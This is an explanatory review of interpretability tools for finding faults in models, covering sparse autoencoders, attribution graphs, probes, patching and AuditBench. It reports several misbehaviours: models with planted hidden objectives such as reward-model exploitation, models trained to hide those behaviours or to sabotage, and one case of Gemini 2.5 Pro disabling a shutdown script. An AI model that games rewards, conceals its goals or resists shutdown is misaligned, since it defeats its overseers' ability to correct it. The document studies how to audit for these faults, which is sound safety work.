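Suppose a hospital's tag appears on half of its pneumonia X-rays and on none of its X-rays without pneumonia, and a classifier relies on it. The tag causes no false alarms on the hospital's X-rays, so slice discovery may have no errors to group. Clustering could separate the pneumonia X-rays with the tag from those without it. If the researcher has only untagged X-rays, clustering can't show the tag either, but an image generated to raise the pneumonia score might contain something like it. Slice discovery becomes useful when the researcher has labelled X-rays of healthy patients that carry the tag, because the classifier will misclassify them as pneumonia.

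## Sparse autoencoders and the search for a hidden objective

Slice discovery needs labelled inputs, and heat-map clustering needs many inputs of the same class. A researcher who studies a language model often has neither, because people ask the model about anything and few of its answers are simply right or wrong. The researcher can still score the words of a single prompt with LIME or SHAP, but the scores reveal little about why the model answered as it did.

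Suppose someone asks for a cornbread recipe and the model adds chocolate. A tool that deletes words from the prompt will show that "cornbread" and "recipe" matter, which is obvious. But two models could respond identically to every version of this prompt, with one adding chocolate because it learned from dessert blogs and the other because it learned that graders reward chocolate. A black-box tool must give both models the same scores, so any trace of the difference has to be in their internals or their training data.

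### Rewriting activations as a few features

A language model's internals are hard to read directly. For each token, a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, passes on 4,096 numbers. Anthropic (2023) argued that individual neurons, each of which computes one activation, are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of learned features. The idea behind it is that a huge collection of text covers a vast number of concepts, but any one sentence involves only a few. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual design. Let x be the list of activations for one token. An encoder turns x into a longer list z, with one value per feature, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

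x̂ = W z + b

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that belongs to one feature, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z. A larger λ pushes more values in z to zero. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest values.

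For example, suppose a layer has two activations, with values (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activations exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also distorts the result slightly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the feature has a value of 4.95 instead of 5.

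### What a visitor to Neuronpedia sees

A sparse autoencoder explains a model globally with a label for each feature, based on examples from a whole dataset, and locally with a list of the features active on one token. For a word in a French contract, the list might include "French text" and "legal language".

Neuronpedia has a page for each feature. The page for feature 38129 in layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B has three labels, each from a different language model. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "scientific texts". GPT-5 wrote that the feature responds to specialised jargon and acronyms, especially from molecular biology. According to o4-mini, it responds to mentions of one protein complex, PRC2. All three labels could fit the same handful of examples, but they imply very different responses to a physics paper. A visitor can test the labels by reading texts that activate the feature, if the page displays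 them, or by trying new sentences.

The page also shows that the feature is active on 0.509% of tokens, and lists the next tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The promoted tokens are a jumble of Czech word endings and programming terms, with tiny effects of 0.06 or 0.07, so the list doesn't help explain what the feature does. A feature in an early layer may affect the answer mainly through later layers, and such a list doesn't capture those indirect effects.

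A more direct test is to change the feature's value and observe the output. Anthropic increased the value of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot then mentioned the bridge in most of its answers.

### How the labels are written

Autoencoders have far too many features for people to label by hand. The one on this Neuronpedia page has 131,072, which is 32 for every activation in the layer. A language model usually writes the labels instead:

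1. The tool collects texts that activate the feature strongly and others that activate it weakly or not at all.
2. A language model compares them and describes what the strongly activating texts have in common.
3. A language model receives the description and some new texts, and estimates how strongly each text activates the feature.
4. The label's score is the correlation between these estimates and the true activations.

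Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that averaging these scores can make an autoencoder look more readable than it is. Suppose nine features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and have labels that score 0.9, while a tenth is active on half of all tokens and has a label that scores 0.1. The plain average is 0.82. Weighting each score by how often its feature is active lowers the average to 0.11, which better reflects what a user will see on a typical token. Smith and colleagues also warn that weak activations often don't fit the label, and that the features active on an arbitrary sentence in Neuronpedia don't seem to match clear explanations.

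### Four teams look for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could find a fault planted in a language model. The fault was the objective of giving whatever answers score highly with reward models, which are programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as a set of habits.

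Four teams then investigated the model for up to three days without knowing what was wrong. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams combined several methods, including sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. A team could use the autoencoder to search the data by picking a suspicious feature and looking up the training texts that activated it most, which could lead to the documents about reward models.

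It is hard to say how much the autoencoders contributed. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages similar in meaning to a query, was a good baseline in the game, and concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability tools than the researchers had realised. The training data was also unusually revealing because it contained documents that described the behaviour. An accidental fault may leave no such documents. The game is therefore good evidence for giving auditors access to training data, but weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders.

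### Google DeepMind compares them with linear probes

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders are better than simpler methods at a practical task, detecting prompts with harmful intent. These included prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to comply. The simple method was a linear probe, which calculates w · x + c from a token's activations x and learns the weights w and the constant c from labelled examples. They compared it with a probe that used only a few autoencoder features, which they expected to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it would have fewer chances to learn misleading cues.

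Smith and colleagues trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the test prompts. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features worked almost perfectly on familiar prompts but were worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what they had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

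Part of the problem is that the autoencoder discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of x, its score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoder exposed a fault in the data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so one of the features that best separated them from the harmful prompts responded to question marks. Smith and colleagues fixed this before the final comparison, so the linear probe's excellent result partly depended on the autoencoder. They doubt they would have noticed the fault using linear probes alone.

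However, simpler tools can find such faults too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, got similar results by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest. Overall, it found no consistent advantage from adding autoencoders to the usual methods.

Marks disputes what the probe experiment shows. Marks argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, because there was never a strong reason to think that relying on a few readable concepts would help a classifier generalise. Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against sparse autoencoders if they miss it and linear probes find it.

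### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

After these results, the DeepMind team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's broader shift, late in 2025, away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards problems on which researchers can measure progress. The team had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders more accurate for a given number of active features, and found that this revealed little about whether the autoencoders were useful.

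The new approach starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and adds complexity only when they fail. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown did, the model always complied. Nanda (2025) gives another example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from 1 December. Anthropic changed a model's activations with a simple method, which worked better than more complex ones.

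*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its goal of fully decomposing networks. But Lindsey gives a reason to keep working on white-box tools. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so what they write may become less informative.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from tasks in which the user already knows the concept. Someone who wants to detect harmful intent can collect examples and train a probe, and someone who wants a model to mention a bridge can just ask it to. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when the user doesn't know which concept to look for, because it supplies a list of candidates. For instance, researchers have used one to find which concepts in news headlines predict clicks.

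This problem made most of the tools fail in the hospital-tag experiments, where people had no reason to suspect a tag. Unlike TCAV, a sparse autoencoder might list "hospital tag" without the user suggesting it. Autoencoders could therefore help, but simpler methods sometimes find the same thing, as in the question-mark example. A fair test has to compare autoencoders with simpler methods on faults that the user doesn't know about. AuditBench does this with AI agents as the users, and CHIVE does it with behaviour that nobody planted.

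Marks also defends sparse autoencoders but attributes only about 35% of the value of interpretability to finding unexpected problems, and more to correcting a known problem without labelled data. Marks and colleagues had used features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's occupations from their biographies, without labels for gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too.

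### Can people read the neurons directly?

All of this work assumes that neurons are too muddled to interpret. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence against neurons.

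The most famous muddled neuron, in an early image classifier, responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped make the original case against neurons, now thinks it detected a V shape shared by both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). In language models, a neuron may start by detecting one pattern and then expand to others connected to it. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" unless you know the history. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of the resulting units have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one function and how many weak activations the count includes.

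Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations studied in another Qwen model to zero raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, from which a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching a neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

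Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron that is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, though its inputs seem unrelated. Its automatic label, which was based on inputs, did not mention "John". They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

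Critics are not persuaded. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Even if each neuron is clear, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also found that Tigges and colleagues had left out a part of their model that processes every token. With that part included, their method keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. These figures don't refute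 the claim that neurons are readable, since explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions, but they do mean that someone still has to choose which neurons to read.

Readable neurons would help non-specialists mainly by giving them access to more models. Neuronpedia can show sparse autoencoder features only for models that have a trained autoencoder, but every network already has neurons. This matters most to researchers who fine-tune an open model, since they can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original. Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026) used such comparisons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also used neurons to detect harmful text without training anything. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers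 trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features had usually done worse than linear probes.

Neurons still need labels, which are no more reliable than the method used to write them. Like the team that failed the auditing game, a researcher who can reach a model only through a paid interface can't see its neurons.

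## Tracing one language-model answer, and interfaces made for non-specialists

A list of active features or neurons shows which concepts a language model represents while it processes a prompt, but not which of them led to its answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show what led to a single answer. A graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the learned features active on them and the most likely next tokens, and its arrows show how much each node contributed to later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

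### Building the graph

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each token separately. The method has six steps:

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs with only a few features active at a time. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
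2. They run the model on one prompt and put the features in place of the MLPs. The features don't reproduce the MLPs perfectly, so "error nodes" supply whatever is missing. Attention stays exactly as it was in the original run.
3. They calculate the arrows between the nodes.
4. They prune the nodes and arrows that had little influence on the answer.
5. They group features with similar roles by hand, such as several that respond to Texas.
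6. They strengthen or suppress these groups in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Keeping attention fixed simplifies the third step, because the features then affect each other linearly. The arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

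Pruning has to count indirect influence too. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from "Texas" features, 3 from features that promote capitals in general, and 1 directly from "Dallas" features. Their shares of the input are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. If "Dallas" also supplies 90% of the input to "Texas", its total influence is 1/6 + 1/3 × 0.9, or about 0.47. For a whole graph, let M be the matrix of such shares. The sum over paths of every length is

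B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph contained both a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a two-step route through "Texas". A tool that deletes words from the prompt could not have shown the two-step route, because "Texas" isn't in the prompt.

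The interventions supported the graph. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the ones that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a mistake. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. "Can't answer" features are active by default when someone asks the model a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name activated some of the familiar-name features, although the model lacked information about his papers. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer.

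This is a plausible diagnosis of a real fault, but the researchers already knew that the answer was wrong. Someone has to choose an answer before making an attribution graph for it, so researchers can't use the graph to find which of a model's millions of answers need examining.

### Why the graph is local, and what it leaves out

The error nodes and the attention patterns both come from one run, so the graph is valid only for that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The examples they published are the successful ones, and even these each capture only a small part of what the model did.

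Attention causes many of the failures. When the model correctly answered "(B)" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features active on the text after "(b)". It did not explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that depended on where attention drew information from, which the method takes as given. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. The researchers found the suppressed "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, which required a hypothesis about what to compare.

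The transcoder may also reproduce the MLPs' outputs through different steps from those the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching features off in the original model. The graph's values for the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but a researcher still has to test the particular path that matters.

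A global version seems within reach at first, because part of each connection's strength is the same for every prompt. But with millions of features, many pairs have strong connections that never matter, because the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. One of their remedies multiplies the fixed part of the connection, V, by a measure of how often the features are active together:

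V(s→t) × E[a(s) × a(t)] / E[a(t)]

where E is the average over many texts. If two features never occur together, the result is zero, however large V is. Unfortunately, the same thing happens if one feature always suppresses the other, so the correction can delete exactly the kind of connection that explained the Karpathy mistake. It also leaves out connections that run through attention. The global approach has worked best in narrow areas such as adding two-digit numbers, where features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features that promote numbers ending in 5.

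### Patching and lenses

Activation patching is a simpler way to test whether part of a network matters, because it needs no transcoder, only two similar prompts with different answers. In *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the model completes one sentence about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum by naming the landmark's city. The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activations at one layer and token replaced by those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the replaced activations were enough to produce the change. If it doesn't, the information may be elsewhere, or the prompts may be a poor match. A changed answer shows only that this location matters for this pair of prompts, so researchers usually repeat the test across many layers, tokens and pairs.

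A lens translates activations into words, which helps researchers decide where to patch. The logit lens takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into a prediction and applies it to an earlier layer. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the list of words it produces for "Tower" at layer 20 of a Llama model has "France" first and "Paris" third. But the list can include words that don't affect the answer and omit information that the model uses.

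The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, uses a separate translation for each layer. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, and the lens averages these tables over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add mostly noise. Their version sorts activations into clusters and largely ignores the clusters that translate badly. In preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original lens did.

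### How outsiders can use these methods

Nobody outside Anthropic can trace Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights are not public. The library circuit-tracer, which Hanna and colleagues published in 2025, applies the method to open models. Its users still need a transcoder for their model, and training one can be expensive. Ameisen and colleagues note that users can substitute simpler transcoders, or even plain neurons, though the results are less clear.

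Neuronpedia requires no programming. It hosts pages on learned features and a demonstration of Ayonrinde and Lindsey's lens. But *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) found no support for activation patching on the site in a comparison of public documentation from August 2026.

MURANO, a package by Bayat Makou and colleagues, is for researchers from any discipline who can write some Python. It combines patching, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, linear probes and other methods, so users don't have to convert one library's output into another's input. For one task with a sparse autoencoder, the main code has 13 statements with MURANO and 24 without it. Its developers also repeated parts of two published studies. They recovered the five attention components that one study had identified as most important, but a related finding held for only two of the three components they tested.

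MURANO was not tested on users. Shorter code saves time for someone who knows which experiment to run, but it doesn't help anyone choose the experiment. One example in the paper strengthens a "California" feature while a model answers unrelated prompts. At the highest setting, all four answers collapsed into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". A beginner might take this as proof that the feature controls the topic, but it mostly shows that a large enough change breaks the model.

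### PatchLens and Transformer Explainer

The website PatchLens lets people use the logit lens and activation patching without programming. It displays a grid of words, with a row for each token and a column for each layer, and users patch by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. The models run on remote servers, so people can study ones with 70 billion parameters or more.

Lincroft and colleagues compared it with Transformer Explainer, a popular website that animates the parts of GPT-2, a small and much older model. They recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two sites. After using the site, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text, then rated their own understanding.

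| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Different prompts of their own, including extended examples | 211 | 27 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

The difference in knowledge was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 more correct answers with Transformer Explainer to 0.34 more with PatchLens, so people might have learned considerably less with PatchLens but are unlikely to have learned much more. About a quarter of the difference came from one question that used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't cover. Participants weren't tested beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

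PatchLens users also judged their understanding less accurately than Transformer Explainer users. When Lincroft and colleagues put self-ratings and test scores on the same scale, the self-ratings were higher on six of nine topics with PatchLens and on one of nine with Transformer Explainer. The comparison is rough, because a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular test score. But the gaps were largest on the topics where PatchLens users did worst, which is worrying in a tool that people may use without a teacher.

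The clearest advantage of PatchLens was that most people wrote their own prompts, usually by adapting questions from the tutorial. After an example about a favourite colour showed that the model has only the information in the prompt, one participant tried the same thing with a favourite kind of pet. Transformer Explainer users almost always added words to the site's default sentence. Part of this difference came from the design of PatchLens, which shows nothing until someone enters a prompt and has a tutorial that suggests prompts to try. Still, trying new inputs is a useful habit for anyone looking for faults.

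The study didn't measure whether anyone could find a fault. The participants learned how language models work in general, and they had no faulty model to investigate. They were also members of the public, whereas a researcher who trains models would already know much of what the test covered. Using a tool to find faults probably requires understanding it, but understanding it isn't enough. In Kaur and colleagues' study, one data scientist correctly confirmed that a SHAP chart matched the data but missed the fault in both.

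### ELIA and its written explanations

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tried to make such tools easier to use by having an AI model explain the charts. ELIA is a website that presents three analyses of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model: heat maps of the prompt's tokens, a map that places the prompt among different types of task, and a simplified attribution graph. A second model, which can process images, receives each chart with a summary of its data and explains it in plain language.

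Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried all three pages. They rated the task map and the attribution graph significantly higher than the heat maps. On a five-point scale, the median rating was 5 for the clarity of the task map and 3 for the ease of using the heat maps. In interviews, however, students described the main graph as overwhelming, and many had relied on the person running the session for help.

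The students also answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices got 95% right, students with intermediate experience 98%, and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts. The study can't support this, because every student had the explanations and the questions may simply have been easy. The measured correlation between experience and score was 0.30, but with 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to strongly positive.

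ELIA automatically checks the statements in its written explanations, and between 87% and 100% passed, depending on the type of analysis. For numbers, the check compares the text with the chart's data. For broader statements, the model that wrote the explanation also judges whether they are plausible. In one published example, it approved a description of the early layers partly because early layers are generally known to handle grammar. A check like this could approve the standard explanation for a model that works in an unusual way, which is the case that matters most for finding faults. Even a perfect score would show only that the text matches the chart. The graph comes from a transcoder with just 512 features per layer, so it may miss much of what the model does.

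*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that lets people decide which words to group together before it calculates SHAP scores for a prompt. In 64% of comparisons, four experts preferred explanations that users had made this way over two automatic alternatives. As with ELIA, the study measured opinions, and nobody had to find a fault.

### When the information is there but the answer is wrong

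Even after researchers have found a fault, reading a model's activations may not help them fix it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention. The test used 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which doctors had judged to contain a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, appeared to detect only 65 of the hazards, or 45%. Yet a linear probe trained on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98.

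The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the activations. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model that routes its calculations through thousands of named concepts that users can adjust. The table shows the best or only result for each method, plus a control that changed random concepts.

| Model | Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
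| Steerling-8B | Hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B | Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen | Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen | Activation patching with an average direction, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen | Similar direction, layer 23, greater strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Both directions for Qwen run from the average activations for missed hazards to the average for detected ones. In the best result, 76% of the missed hazards remained uncorrected, and that figure may be too favourable because the researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on. The table also leaves out new false alarms among the harmless cases.

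The failure of this sparse autoencoder is weak evidence about better ones. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only these 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its features were active on each token, so it was not very sparse. They think later layers cancelled out the changes they made. But no detection changed, even when they altered random features, and a software error that kept the changes from reaching the model would give the same result.

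The gap between what the model represents and what it answers is also uncertain, because the program that graded the answers searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed others such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better version raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%. At least 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed had therefore been detected, and some of the apparent corrections may have been only changes of wording. Basu and colleagues argue that the grading problem doesn't bias their comparison, since it affects answers both before and after the changes. But they also used the faulty grades to calculate the directions, so the directions may partly reflect how the model phrases its advice.

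The probe may have succeeded partly by detecting who wrote each case. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. Labelling every doctor-written case hazardous and every other case harmless would be right 80% of the time. The probe was right 96% of the time, so it must have used more than the source of the text. But it already had an AUC of 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that much of its success came from the choice of words. Testing the probe on the doctor-written cases alone would help to separate these explanations.

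White-box tools may still be good at detecting faults. If the probe works on new cases, a hospital could use it to flag messages for a nurse to read, as Basu and colleagues suggest, without changing the language model. But the probe needed hundreds of cases labelled by doctors, and it was trained to detect only the kind of hazard they labelled. The researchers also knew from the start that the model missed hazards, so their attempt to repair that fault doesn't show whether the same tools would help someone discover an unknown one.

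## AuditBench: thirteen tool configurations compared on models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested whether tools help an investigator discover an unknown fault. They planted 14 behaviours in language models, gave an investigator agent (Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic) one extra tool at a time, and counted how often it worked out what was wrong. An agent can start afresh thousands of times, whereas a human team can play an auditing game like the one in 2025 only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

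### How the test works

The benchmark contains 56 models, all fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some always flatter the user, some become much peppier as a conversation goes on, and some slightly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy. Others give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behave normally with everyone else.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that has the behaviour, and each chat with these models starts with instructions that identify them as that model. The researchers also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

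Each run has four steps:

1. The agent receives ordinary chat access to a model, plus one tool.
2. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting the tool's output.
3. It makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour.
4. Another language model checks whether any of the ten is right.

Each of the 13 configurations had 896 runs, 16 per model. One configuration was chat alone, so the experiment directly measures uplift, which Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists could not do.

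The scoring is generous, however. Nine wrong guesses carry no penalty, and every model has a planted behaviour, so the results can't show how often a tool would lead someone to report a fault in a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test that did include sound models. A human working with an auditing agent identified three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it, and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

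### The tools

Three of the black-box tools get text from a model in ways that a normal chat doesn't. Prefilling sets the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue plain text. A fourth tool, Petri, is an automated auditor that holds long conversations with the model in preset scenarios. The agent can read summaries of the 50 conversations that scored highest for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

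Prefilling, user sampling and text completion also come in "scaffolded" versions. In these, a second copy of Haiku 4.5 writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, the tool runs the model on all of them, and the agent receives all the prompts and responses together.

Steering vectors change a model's activations while it answers. To make an honesty vector, the researchers ran each model on an honest answer and a dishonest one, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

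v = h(honest) − h(dishonest)

The tool then adds c × v to the activations at every token, where c sets the strength. Suppose a layer has two activations, which are (2, 1) for the honest answer and (1, 3) for the dishonest one. Then v is (1, −2), and at the researchers' chosen strength of 0.75, activations of (4, 4) become (4.75, 2.5). The researchers made another vector by comparing answers that open with a confession to answers that open blandly. The agent receives both a normal reply and a steered one to every message it sends.

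The logit lens, which produces the grid of words in PatchLens, comes from the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. Its output is often unreadable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B on one passage, and proposed learning a separate translation for each layer. AuditBench uses the original lens and keeps only the tokens where the prediction at layer 50 differs greatly from the final one. The sparse autoencoder tool lists the labelled features active at each token, after a language model has filtered out grammatical features and incoherent groups.

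An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to answer questions in plain English about the original's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. Some asked whether a film review was positive, some asked about a chatbot's instructions, and most asked for the words just before or after the activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the tool adds an activation vector v from the original model to the oracle's own activations h:

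h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

‖h‖ is the length of h, so the added vector always has the same length as h. For example, if h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 2), the tool adds (0, 5). In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used models that output hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The oracle's answer was correct 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. They warn that oracles often give wrong answers with no indication of uncertainty.

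Oracles should suit non-specialists, who can simply ask a question, but the agent in AuditBench can't ask its own. The oracle, logit lens and autoencoder tools each return fixed results for the same 50 general prompts, while the agent can give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to try. A researcher who chose the prompts and questions might get more from the white-box tools than the agent did.

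### Which tools helped

| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

If the runs were independent, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The runs cover only 14 behaviours, so results on new behaviours could differ by much more, but the gains from scaffolding are too large to dismiss.

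It is less clear what produced them. The agent with a scaffolded tool could read a hundred extra responses per call, and these didn't count towards its 25,000 tokens. No configuration gave the agent a similar batch of ordinary chat prompts, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the unusual formats and how much from seeing more of the model's behaviour. A researcher could start with the explanation that is easier to test, by having a language model write a hundred varied questions and reading the answers.

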